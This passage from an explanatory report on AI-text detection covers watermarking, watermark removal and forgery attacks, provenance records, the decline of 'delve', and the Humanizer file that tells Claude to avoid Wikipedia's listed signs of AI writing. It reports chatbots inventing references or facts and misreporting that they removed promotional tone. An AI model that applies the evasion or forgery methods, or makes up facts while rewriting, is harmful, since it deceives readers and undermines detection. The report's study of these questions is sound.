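A false-positive rate of 1% is also far too high for accusing students. If scores in OpenAI's test are distributed like those of the green-list watermark, lowering that rate to three in 100,000 would cut detection of unedited 200-token passages from 80% to about 20%. Detection would work much better on a thesis, which has many more tokens.

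OpenAI wrote in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that an earlier text watermark it had developed withstood local changes but not translation or rewording by another model, which made it "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". Aaronson mentions more recent work on watermarks at the level of ideas, which should be harder to remove because a paraphrase keeps the ideas. He writes that these seem to work but that nobody has proved any guarantee for them.

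### Forging a watermark

A forger instead wants text that the company's model never generated to pass the company's test. The forger could then write a threat or a libel and make it look like the model's output.

With the green list, for example, a forger might learn the pattern by counting words. Suppose a certain word normally follows "the" 2% of the time. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the rate rises to about 3.5% if the word is green after "the" and falls to about 0.5% if it is red. In 2,000 occurrences of "the", the word will follow about 70 times if it is green or 10 times if it is red, compared with 40 without the watermark. That difference is easy to see, and a forger can get 2,000 occurrences from a chatbot cheaply.

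Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated this sort of estimate in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. They could forge or remove leading watermarks with an average success rate above 80% after spending less than $50 on queries. Their attack used only ordinary answers from the model and never recovered the key. Keeping the key secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, is therefore not enough to protect a watermark if attackers can infer the key's effects from the output.

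The same ETH Zurich group tried the attack on Google's SynthID-Text and reported in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that the scheme is hard to forge. They had not adapted the attack to SynthID-Text, so a forger who did might succeed more often.

Designers can make the pattern harder to learn by letting each list depend on more of the preceding words, because a forger sees "the" thousands of times but rarely sees any particular sequence of four words. But this also makes the watermark more fragile. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, 56% of positions stay intact when each list depends on one earlier word, but only 24% do when it depends on four. At the other extreme, a scheme called Unigram uses one fixed green list, so it resists editing but is comparatively easy to learn.

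People can also get a genuine watermark onto someone else's writing. If a user asks Claude to translate a human essay, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries the watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too little for the test to detect the watermark.

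### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, ask whether a better design could fix the problem of removal. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to resist specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two things:

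- a way to judge whether a response to the prompt is as good as the original
- a way to make small random changes that fairly often keep the quality, and that can lead, one after another, from any good response to almost any other.

To remove a watermark, an attacker can repeatedly change a short piece of the text and keep each change that doesn't lower the quality. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which scheme was used. A watermark with a low false-positive rate has to leave most good responses unmarked, since otherwise it would flag people who happened to write them. After enough changes, the text is close to a random pick from all the good responses, so it is probably unmarked.

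The attacker can change the meaning of the original text, which leaves more room for changes than a paraphrase would. For example, a student who wants a B needs an essay worth a B, but it can make different points from the one the chatbot wrote.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on text from a small Llama 2 model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the altered text with the original on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered text).

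| Scheme | Average z before | Average z after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Unigram | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| EXP, related to Aaronson's scheme | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

All three averages fall below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The loss of quality looks small, but the preference scores cover only texts where the attack succeeded.

The assumption about judging quality has become easier to meet since 2023. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a text is easier than writing one, so any model that can write a good response should also be able to grade it, and an attacker can use the watermarked model itself as the judge. The assumption about small changes is harder to verify. It may be impossible to turn one good essay into another through small changes while keeping every intermediate version good, or it may take too many steps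 to be worthwhile.

Other cryptographers have proved that certain watermarks can't be removed without ruining the text, provided the attacker knows too little about good writing to produce it without the watermarked model. The two results are compatible because they assume attackers of different ability. Capable models that anyone can download make the more capable attacker more realistic. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping machine text out of training data or making cheating less convenient.

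### Who may run the test

A teacher can benefit from a watermark only if someone lets her test for it. The blogger Mowshowitz says such a scheme should include a checking service that anyone can query. But a cheat can then keep rewording a text until the service no longer detects the watermark, and a forger can use the same feedback to gradually add the watermark to human text.

Companies have mostly restricted access to their detectors. Aaronson writes that Google limited its text detector so heavily that it was of little use to professors checking whether students were cheating. He sent them to Pangram, which needs no key. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, says most people are likewise unable to check text for Claude's watermark.

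OpenAI gives a different reason for keeping its detector off the public web: the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Someone who reads "no watermark found" as proof of human authorship will be wrong whenever the text came from another company's model, or from OpenAI's own model and was then edited. In 2024, OpenAI also worried that a text watermark could stigmatise non-native speakers who use AI to help them write. Better accuracy wouldn't protect these users, because a detector would be correct that they had used AI.

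If a key leaks, the company can switch to a new one, as Kerckhoffs recommended. But texts marked with the old key lose much of their value as evidence, because anyone could have produced them after the leak.

### Marks that anyone can verify

Fairoze, Garg and Jha propose a watermark that hides a digital signature in the text. Only the company can create the signature, because doing so requires its secret key, but anyone can check it with the public key. The software generates a stretch of text, signs it, and writes the signature into the words that follow. To store each digit of the signature, it generates a short phrase and applies a fixed public formula that turns any phrase into a 0 or a 1. If the result is the wrong digit, it generates another phrase. This takes two tries on average.

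A signature guards against forgery even if everything except the secret key is public. It doesn't make the mark harder to remove, and may make removal slightly easier, since evaders can check for themselves whether the mark is gone. It also needs long texts. If a signature has 300 bits and each bit takes three words, it takes up 900 words, and without error correction, changing a single phrase can make it invalid.

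### When other models learn the watermark

Developers train models on text from the web, which now includes a great deal of output from other companies' chatbots, and some deliberately train on a stronger model's answers. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark, which can be statistically clear even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

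The test counts green tokens in the new model's output, as the test for a single text does, but uses far more text. If training has raised the green share from 50% to 50.5%, a 500-word essay gives an average z of about 0.2, which is too small to detect, while a million words give a z of 10. A company that suspects a competitor of copying its model could therefore collect a large amount of the competitor's output and test it with its own key. A student who uses the competitor's model runs little extra risk of a false match.

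In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained models that produce watermarked text by themselves, without special sampling software. A developer could therefore build a watermark into a model before releasing its weights. But the models lost this ability after further training on ordinary text, and watermarks that barely change the model's probabilities took far more examples to learn.

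A watermark can spread to new models through their training data because developers without the key can't see the pattern to filter it out. They can filter out a word once they hear that chatbots overuse it.

### Signed provenance records

A company can also attach a signed statement of where the content came from, instead of hiding a signal in it. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which developed it. A camera or an image generator computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds statements such as the name of the tool, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the picture or the statements.

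Forging signed metadata requires forging a signature or stealing a key. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that signed metadata therefore has no false positives, whereas even rare errors by a watermark detector add up over billions of texts. But removing the metadata takes no skill, and OpenAI notes that it can disappear when someone uploads a file, resizes it or takes a screenshot.

Although a valid record is strong evidence of an image's origin, a missing one is almost no evidence either way. Suppose half of 1,000 images come from AI tools that sign everything, and 90% of the records get lost on the way to the viewer. The 50 images that still have a record all come from those tools. Of the 950 without one, 450 also do, so finding no record lowers the probability that an image came from an AI tool only from 50% to 47%.

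The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that they are true, because the signer may have been mistaken or deceived. For example, a camera can add a valid signature to a photograph of a screen that displays a fake.

Records of this kind work poorly for text, because people copy and paste words between programs, which leaves the record behind. A writing program could sign a document together with its editing history, but it could not detect whether the person at the keyboard was composing or copying from a chatbot on another screen. OpenAI now puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in its images, so that the watermark may remain if the record is lost. For text, the companies rely on the watermark.

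### Marking laws and what companies do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark their systems' output, including text, so that machines can identify it. Providers must do this as far as is technically feasible, and tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. In June 2026, the European Commission published a final code with practical steps for complying, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signing the code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by August.

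The law also weakens the concern that held OpenAI back in 2023, because a company loses fewer customers by watermarking if its main competitors have to do the same.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Aaronson had hoped that the state would solve the competition problem by requiring everyone to watermark text. A 2025 amendment moved the start of the act's main duties to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. Large providers must offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made an image, video or sound recording. None of the three companies gives the public this kind of access for text.

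| Company | Watermark | Text that carries it | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's output | Heavily restricted |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex output for eligible EU users; API output if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

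Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the current Claude models and many older ones as supported. On several older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations are among those who can apply to use the detector, so a university may now get the access that Aaronson's colleagues had asked Google for.

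OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company did not make watermarking a global default, and businesses that build on its models can leave it off. OpenAI also plans to open-source the method, which should do little harm if the watermark's security depends on the key.

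A person who runs a downloaded model at home can avoid all of this. The usual watermark is added by the software that samples the tokens, and anyone who controls that software can leave it out.

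## 2024: "delve" is named as a ChatGPT word and its use falls

Nobody put the word "delve" into ChatGPT's prose on purpose, as a company does with a watermark, and anyone can search for it without a key. Scientific abstracts give a clear record of its rise, because authors publish more than a million biomedical ones a year. In PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, "delves" appeared 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 times in early 2024, according to Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*

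Researchers and social media users noticed such words at about the same time. In March 2024, a team studying peer reviews for AI conferences pointed to six adjectives, including "commendable" and "meticulous". Gray (2025) notes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that some common adjectives were ten to thirty times as frequent in 2023 reviews as in earlier ones. In April the same team picked out "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" in papers. "Delve", which neither study highlighted, became notorious online. Juzek and Ward cite social media posts from 30 March and 1 April, and an essay from 31 March called "Delving into 'delve'". By 8 April, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models overuse certain words.

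Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts from summaries of papers published in 2020. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in them, compared with 0.32 in PubMed abstracts overall. The word was therefore strong evidence of a chatbot. But the generated abstracts were about 200 words long, so at most 4% of them contained "delves", and its absence was almost no evidence that a person had written the text.

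### Measuring excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) compared how often words appeared in PubMed abstracts with how often they would have expected them to appear based on earlier years, just as statisticians estimated excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. Their paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

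For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it each year. They extended the 2021–2022 trend in a straight line to 2024, leaving out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. If *p* is the word's actual share in 2024 and *q* is its predicted share, its excess ratio is *p*/*q* and its excess gap is *p* − *q*. "Delves" had a ratio of 28.0. The gap is more useful for common words such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted.

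A high ratio alone doesn't show chatbot use, since "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017. Most excess words in earlier years came from subjects that researchers had begun to study, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir" during the pandemic. In 2024 there were 454 excess words, more than twice as many as at the height of the pandemic, but 379 of them were matters of style. Two thirds of those style words were verbs.

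If language models explain all of the extra 5.2% of abstracts containing "potential", they processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. A list of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6%, and a separate list of ten common words, including "across", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4%. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a processed abstract may contain none of the listed words.

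The bound was about 5% for the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues warn that the gap may not reflect a real difference in use. Native English speakers might use chatbots just as often but be better at noticing and deleting unnatural words.

### Why models overuse some words

To test whether ChatGPT was repeating the habits of its training data, Juzek and Ward looked for 21 overused words in arXiv abstracts, news texts and Wikipedia. Nearly all were far less common there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. They also checked a popular theory that "delve" came from the people who rated ChatGPT's answers, some of whom may have spoken varieties of English, such as Nigerian English, in which the word is more common. They found no variety that favoured the 21 words in a collection of English from around the world, but most of its national samples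 contain only about a million words, too few to draw firm conclusions about a rare verb.

They then measured how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The base model predicted both about equally well (1.62 for human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's). The chat model, which Meta had tuned further, predicted ChatGPT's text clearly better (0.89 against 1.05). This suggests that the tendency toward such prose develops during tuning, but tuning includes training on example conversations as well as preference training.

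To test preference training more directly, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with several of the overused words and one without. Overall, participants had no significant preference. When the first sentence contained "delve", they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because some had already heard about the word. The test also disadvantaged the overused words, because ChatGPT had to include them whether or not they suited the paper.

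In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) repeated the experiment with a better design. They compared a base and a tuned version of Llama 3.2 to find words that tuning had made more common. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of abstracts for each of 50 papers. For 30 of the papers, they paired an abstract containing many of these words with one of similar length containing few. They excluded every abstract containing a notorious word such as "delve". They recruited 90% of the participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia because AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In 4,039 choices, participants preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

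Such a slight preference can have a large effect in training. Meta tuned Llama 3 with *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. If a share *w* of raters prefers one answer in a pair, full training multiplies the model's odds of writing that answer by (*w*/(1 − *w*))^(1/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. With *w* = 0.524 and β = 0.1, a common choice, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6.

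That is still too little to explain why the tuned Llama 3.2 used "underscore" 29 times as often as the base model. Either real raters had stronger preferences than these participants, or other parts of the tuning contributed. *Not X, but When* (2026), which tracked a Mandarin sentence pattern through the training of several models, also points to more than one cause. In Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama, preference training increased the pattern's use about eight times as much as the earlier training on examples did. But in two other model families, training on examples alone increased it substantially.

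When participants compared Juzek and Ward's pairs of abstracts, they preferred the wordier one 54.5% of the time if it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time if it did. Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" had begun to put people off, as "delve" had. If so, real raters may well mark down notorious words without being prompted, too.

### The fall that began in April 2024

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of all 1.29 million papers posted from January 2018 to December 2024 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, often before a journal has accepted them. Use of the words that the peer-review team named in March and April 2024 had been rising since ChatGPT appeared, but began to fall that April. "Delve" peaked between January and March 2024. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also uses heavily, kept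 rising, while use of "is" and "are", which it tends to use sparingly, kept falling.

Geng and Trotta think the publicity gave certain words a bad reputation, so authors deleted them or chose chatbot outputs without them. Authors could also forbid the words in the prompt. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four of them while revising abstracts, it still used them, but much less. They think the use of "significant" didn't decline because the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion. Their own April 2024 paper had named it, but by early 2025 that paper had only 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for the two studies that named the words whose use fell.

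This makes "significant" a useful but imperfect comparison. It got less attention than "delve", but it is also a more common word, and a new model might drop showy words while keeping ordinary ones.

Leiter, Belouadi and colleagues (2024) saw the same decline in a sample of 7,144 arXiv papers. They suggested that it "perhaps" had to do with newer models, above all GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They did not test this, and they date the start of the decline to early 2024, before GPT-4o's release.

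The fall began in April, the month before GPT-4o's release, so GPT-4o can't have started it. Geng and Trotta add that a new model would take time to affect published abstracts, whereas an author can delete a word minutes before posting a paper. The timing therefore favours their explanation for April. It is much weaker evidence about the following months, when both causes could have contributed, and it doesn't rule out an unannounced change to an older model that spring.

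Juzek and Ward's 2024 paper contains a better test because it shows how often two models used the words before any author could edit them.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5, uses per million words | GPT-4o-mini, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| delves | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 163 | 316 |
| realm | 11 | 55 |
| showcasing | 30 | 58 |
| underscores | 60 | 1,049 |

GPT-4o-mini used "delves" about an eighth as often as the older model, so authors switching to it could explain much of that word's later decline. But it used "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" two to five times as often, and all three still became less common in arXiv abstracts. If authors had switched models and pasted in the output unedited, these words should have become more common, so their decline is good evidence that people were removing them.

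These results have limits. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller relative of GPT-4o, although a check on 500 GPT-4o abstracts showed no noticeable difference. Juzek and Ward had the models write biomedical abstracts from notes, while many arXiv authors ask a chatbot to polish their own draft. Juzek and Ward also gave no figures for the GPT-4 versions already in use in early 2024.

Published papers alone can't show whether a word became less common because models changed or because authors began deleting it. Suppose half of all authors use a chatbot that puts a certain word in 4% of abstracts, and nobody else uses the word. If authors always leave it in, it will appear in 2% of all abstracts. That share will fall to 1% if the next model uses the word half as often, or if authors start deleting it half the time.

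To tell whether authors or changes to ChatGPT caused the fall, researchers would need raw output from each version in use from late 2023 onwards, generated from the same drafts and prompts. If the rate of "delve" in that output stayed level through April 2024 while its rate in new papers fell, authors were responsible. OpenAI's stored conversations would be better evidence, because they contain what ChatGPT wrote for people working on papers.

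### What happened to the words afterwards

Yearly figures can hide when use of "delve" began to fall. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) report in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* that the share of publications containing the word in Dimensions, a large academic database, rose from 0.46% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2024. The 2024 figure includes papers published before the word became notorious, and papers written before then but published later.

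*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks abstracts from the open-access publisher MDPI through 2025 and shows the decline in "delve".

| Share of MDPI abstracts containing the word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
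| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |

Publicity doesn't fully explain these differences. Geng and Trotta named both "crucial" and "enhance" in their April 2024 paper, but only "crucial" fell. "Underscore" kept rising, which fits the raw outputs, where GPT-4o-mini used the word far more than its predecessor did. By 2025 many authors had moved to newer models whose word use had changed again.

Less famous words also rose and then fell. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) sampled computer science abstracts from arXiv and divided 2014 to 2025 into nine overlapping three-year periods. For each period, they picked the 100 words whose use had changed most and had a language model classify each as a style or topic word. Far more style words rose and then fell in the period from October 2022 to September 2025 than in any earlier one. Topic words showed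 no comparable jump. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave the cause open and note that newer models may have contributed.

The use of a word like "delve" can fall without people using chatbots less. Jagadeesan and colleagues also present a mathematical model of authors who decide how much of their work to give to a chatbot and how much to edit the result. An author whose own prose contains enough suspicious phrases to get flagged has to clean up the text whether or not a chatbot wrote it, so she may as well let the chatbot write more. Under certain assumptions about how much effort editing takes, some authors therefore use chatbots more once readers start looking for the signs, however severe the penalty.

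Measurements of overall vocabulary also indicate that chatbot use has not declined. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the combined rate of 20 words that AI models favour rose in arXiv abstracts from 0.240% in 2015 to 0.548% in 2025, with a similar proportional rise in the papers themselves.

### Why estimates for a whole corpus still work

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the lower bound into an estimate of the actual share. They used 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers. Let β now stand for the share of papers that a language model helped to write. The share *q* that contains a given word is then

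*q* = (1 − β) × *p*(human) + β × *p*(LLM),

where *p*(human) and *p*(LLM) are the shares of unassisted and assisted papers that contain the word. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate *p*(human) from the trend between 2018 and 2022. They can't observe *p*(LLM), but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (*q* − *p*(human)) / (1 − *p*(human)).

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", while the trend predicted 33%. The formula gives 0.17/0.67, so a language model had worked on at least 25% of abstracts. The bound is more accurate when the word list is long enough that almost every assisted text contains at least one of the words, because *p*(LLM) is then close to 1. In simulations with a known answer, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true value.

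By this method, authors were using language models in about 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025. The figure for papers is higher partly because a paper counts if its authors used a model in any section. The estimate for abstracts for all of 2024 is 31%, more than twice the earlier lower bound of 13.5%.

These estimates hardly depend on "delve". Holzwarth and colleagues start from the same 379 style words, many of them so ordinary that few authors would think to avoid them. Words this ordinary are also almost useless for judging a single abstract. If 68% of abstracts had help from a language model, the formula implies that about 58% of those contain "these", compared with 33% of the rest. Finding "these" in an abstract then raises the probability of such help from 68% to only 79%. A reader who relied on the word would wrongly suspect a third of the authors who wrote without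 a model.

In 10,000 abstracts, however, chance alone moves the share containing "these" by only about half a percentage point, so an excess of 17 points is clearly not due to chance. Estimating the excess across a corpus also doesn't require identifying which abstracts account for it, and nobody is accused if the estimate is slightly wrong.

Geng and Trotta found a similar contrast when they ran Binoculars, a detector for single texts, on arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2025. Its average score did not change over the years, although word frequencies clearly did. The score barely changed even when GPT-4o-mini had revised every abstract.

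### When people pick up the words themselves

Chatbot vocabulary can also lose its value as evidence because people start to use it. Geng and Trotta noted in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) that an author might write in ChatGPT's style without having used it for that paper. Juzek and Ward found that almost all of their 21 words had been becoming more common before ChatGPT, so chatbots may have sped up an existing trend.

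Speech can help show whether people have absorbed chatbot vocabulary, because people usually talk without a chatbot's help. Leiter and colleagues report that Yakura and colleagues studied 20,000 YouTube channels and found increasing use of these words. Another group found a similar increase in scientific talks. Neither result proves that people have absorbed the words, since a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot wrote. Unscripted conversation would be stronger evidence.

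When people adopt a tell, its false-positive rate rises, which doesn't happen when only the models change. In the opening example, the tell appeared in 40% of machine texts and 4% of human ones, and a text containing it had a 71% chance of being machine-written. If people start using it in 10% of their texts, that chance falls to 50% and the false-positive rate rises from 4% to 10%.

Corpus estimates of chatbot use are vulnerable too, because they rely on a forecast of how people would write without chatbots. In one calculation, Holzwarth and colleagues found that 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one word from a fixed list, and estimated that 68% had help from a language model. Those figures imply a forecast that about 84% of unassisted papers would contain a word from the list. If people had picked up enough chatbot habits to raise the true figure to 88%, the estimate would drop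 to about 58%.

People who avoid the words push the estimate the other way. Holzwarth and colleagues say it is unclear which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of chatbots' direct editing. Surveys give some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing, close to the 77% of full papers that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate for that year.

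## 2025 to 2026: Wikipedia's list of signs becomes a rewriting instruction

Wikipedia's editors have to judge individual articles, unlike the researchers who could count "delve" across a million abstracts. Since late 2023, the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup has searched the encyclopedia for undisclosed chatbot text. In August 2025, the group published the patterns it kept seeing as Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Five months later, an entrepreneur turned the list into instructions for a chatbot to avoid those patterns.

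### What the editors published

The guide covers wording, formatting and leftovers from chatbot use, with examples from real edits. Some leftovers are nearly conclusive evidence, such as a citation whose address field reads "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30". Most signs are weaker. Chatbots tend to inflate a subject's importance, credit opinions to unnamed experts, and write "serves as" instead of "is", but people do all of this too. The editors therefore present the guide as advice, and Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting unreviewed chatbot pages relies only on the most objective signs.

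The editors care more about the problems behind the signs than about the signs themselves. In August 2025 someone added a sentence to the article on a pancake restaurant in Adelaide, saying that ABC News had mentioned the restaurant. The reference given for this did not exist. An editor who knows that chatbots dwell on media coverage has a reason to check such a reference, but someone who only tidies the wording removes that reason and leaves the invented reference in place. The editors ask people not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because "that could just make detection harder". A copy of the guide from November 2025 already contains this warning and the remark that polished text may hide the surface defects and keep the deeper ones.

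The editors also sort suspicious words by the period in which they tend to appear together.

| Period | Main model | Words listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | 19 | delve, tapestry, testament, pivotal |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | 12 | align with, fostering, pivotal, showcasing |
| From mid-2025 | GPT-5 | 4 | emphasizing, enhance, highlighting, showcasing |

Only "emphasizing" is on all three lists. The lists may be getting shorter partly because editors have had less time to study the newest models, and the guide describes the periods as rough. But for the latest period it also refers to words about media coverage, such as "profiled in" and "active social media presence". Those phrases come from a tendency to try to prove that a subject is notable, which can persist even when the wording changes.

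The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* notes that the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs. Suppose three signs are each three times as common in machine text as in human text, and occur independently. Finding one triples the odds that a machine wrote the text, and finding all three multiplies them by 27. Looking for a combination protects human writers who happen to use a single sign, such as the word "pivotal". It doesn't help when someone gives a chatbot the whole list of signs to avoid, because all three then disappear together.

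### Humanizer

On 17 January 2026 the technology entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, a free plugin for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code (Edwards, 2026, *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*). It uses a "skill" file, a set of written instructions that Claude Code adds to the prompt. Chen's file listed 24 patterns for Claude to avoid, all taken from Wikipedia's guide. He thought it "really handy" that Wikipedia had collected them. Humanizer is thus a case of absorption through users' prompts.

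More than 1,600 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by the following Monday. By 21 November it had 71,900 stars and 5,600 forks, or copies that others can modify, according to Star History's *blader/humanizer* (2026). Stars are only bookmarks and don't measure use. Claude Marketplaces lists 13,400 installations through one service, though some people may have installed it twice or never run it. Hermes Agent, an assistant from the company Nous Research, comes with a 34-pattern version of Humanizer, so its users have it without having looked for it.

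Neither Chen's file nor Edwards's article measures whether readers or detectors are less likely to recognise the rewritten text as machine-generated. Slashdot's *Wikipedia's Guide to Spotting AI Is Now Being Used To Hide AI* (2026) quotes a brief informal test in which the output sounded more casual and less precise, but the test did not use a set of readers or a detector. Edwards also warned that the file would not make text more accurate and might make Claude worse at programming.

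Some of the instructions may not help. Chen's *Humanizer* lists the passive voice as a sign to remove. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, and his colleagues took 12,000 human texts, gave the first half of each to language models to continue, and compared the results. According to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, they found that the models tended to avoid the passive. Removing more of it would make the text less like the human samples.

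The file also encourages opinions, the first person and a few loose ends, and describes prose that "reads like a Wikipedia article" as soulless. This may improve a blog post, but an editor would immediately notice the author's mixed feelings in an encyclopedia article. Thousands of people now use the file, and if their chatbots copy its sample phrases, those phrases will become signs of machine-generated text too. Wikipedia's editors can read the file to learn which phrases to look for.

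### Phrases and emoji

Stock phrases are the easiest tells to forbid, since the user can name them and then search the result for them. Chatbots don't comply perfectly, as Geng and Trotta found with GPT-4o-mini. Tone is harder to forbid, and the editors report that chatbots often insert promotional language while claiming to have removed it. New phrases also replace old ones. Druck (2026) found in *AI Tells* that 11 well-known tells had weakened by 21% to 50% across the main model families while others appeared.

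Emoji are even easier to remove. They are a known set of characters, so a few lines of code can delete them all from a text, or add some, without a language model. According to the guide, they appear in front of headings and bullet points, mostly in comments on discussion pages. The Washington Post analysed more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025. RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT* reports that 70% contained an emoji and about a third contained a check mark.

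In principle, the absence of emoji could also suggest that a machine wrote a message. Suppose a chatbot leaves emoji out of 30% of its messages, as the Post's figure implies. In a group of friends who leave them out of only 10%, a message without emoji triples the odds that a machine wrote it. On a forum where people leave them out of 90%, the same message cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

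The two human rates are invented, and RTÉ gives no human rate to compare with ChatGPT's. The 70% is also an average over all kinds of requests, and ChatGPT may use emoji more or less often when someone asks it for a text to a friend. The heavy use of emoji in chatbot answers is well documented for that period, but the idea that a casual message without emoji looks machine-written is a guess. In either case, the sender can add or delete emoji in a second.

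### Missing facts

The third kind of tell is genericness, the loss of specific facts. According to the editors, this happens because language models favour likely continuations. The web describes most notable people in warm, general terms, while any particular fact about one of them is rare. In the guide's example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which makes a bigger claim but contains less information.

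A chatbot can easily replace a specific fact with generic praise, but the praise doesn't contain the information needed to restore the fact. If an encyclopedia covers 500 people whom someone might call a titan of industry, all 500 articles can end up with that phrase. To restore the train-coupling device, a writer has to know which of the 500 the article is about and what that person did. A user who forbids "revolutionary" and "titan" will perhaps get "an important industrialist", which is less absurd but no more informative.

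Some of Humanizer's own examples show that a model asked to improve a text may add facts that weren't in the original. In one, the original sentence says that the Haolai River in China is "of interest to researchers and conservationists". The improved version cites a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the claim that some kinds of fish live only there. The original mentions neither the survey nor the fish. Another example adds a weekly market and an 18th-century church to a description of an Ethiopian town with a "rich cultural heritage".

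Chen may have looked these facts up or invented them as illustrations. A model that imitates the examples without a source has to invent its facts. The result would no longer look generic, but it would be worse than the original, because a vague sentence about a river misleads hardly anyone, whereas readers may rely on a survey that doesn't exist. The editors had warned of this outcome. Chen's file tells the model to preserve the meaning, and the version that Claude Marketplaces describes forbids dropping facts without cause, but neither rule supplies facts missing from the draft.

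A user can honestly make the text more specific by giving the chatbot notes from an interview or letting it search the web. Searching only helps if someone checks the result, because the editors have found that newer chatbots attribute opinions to named sources whether or not those sources contain anything similar.

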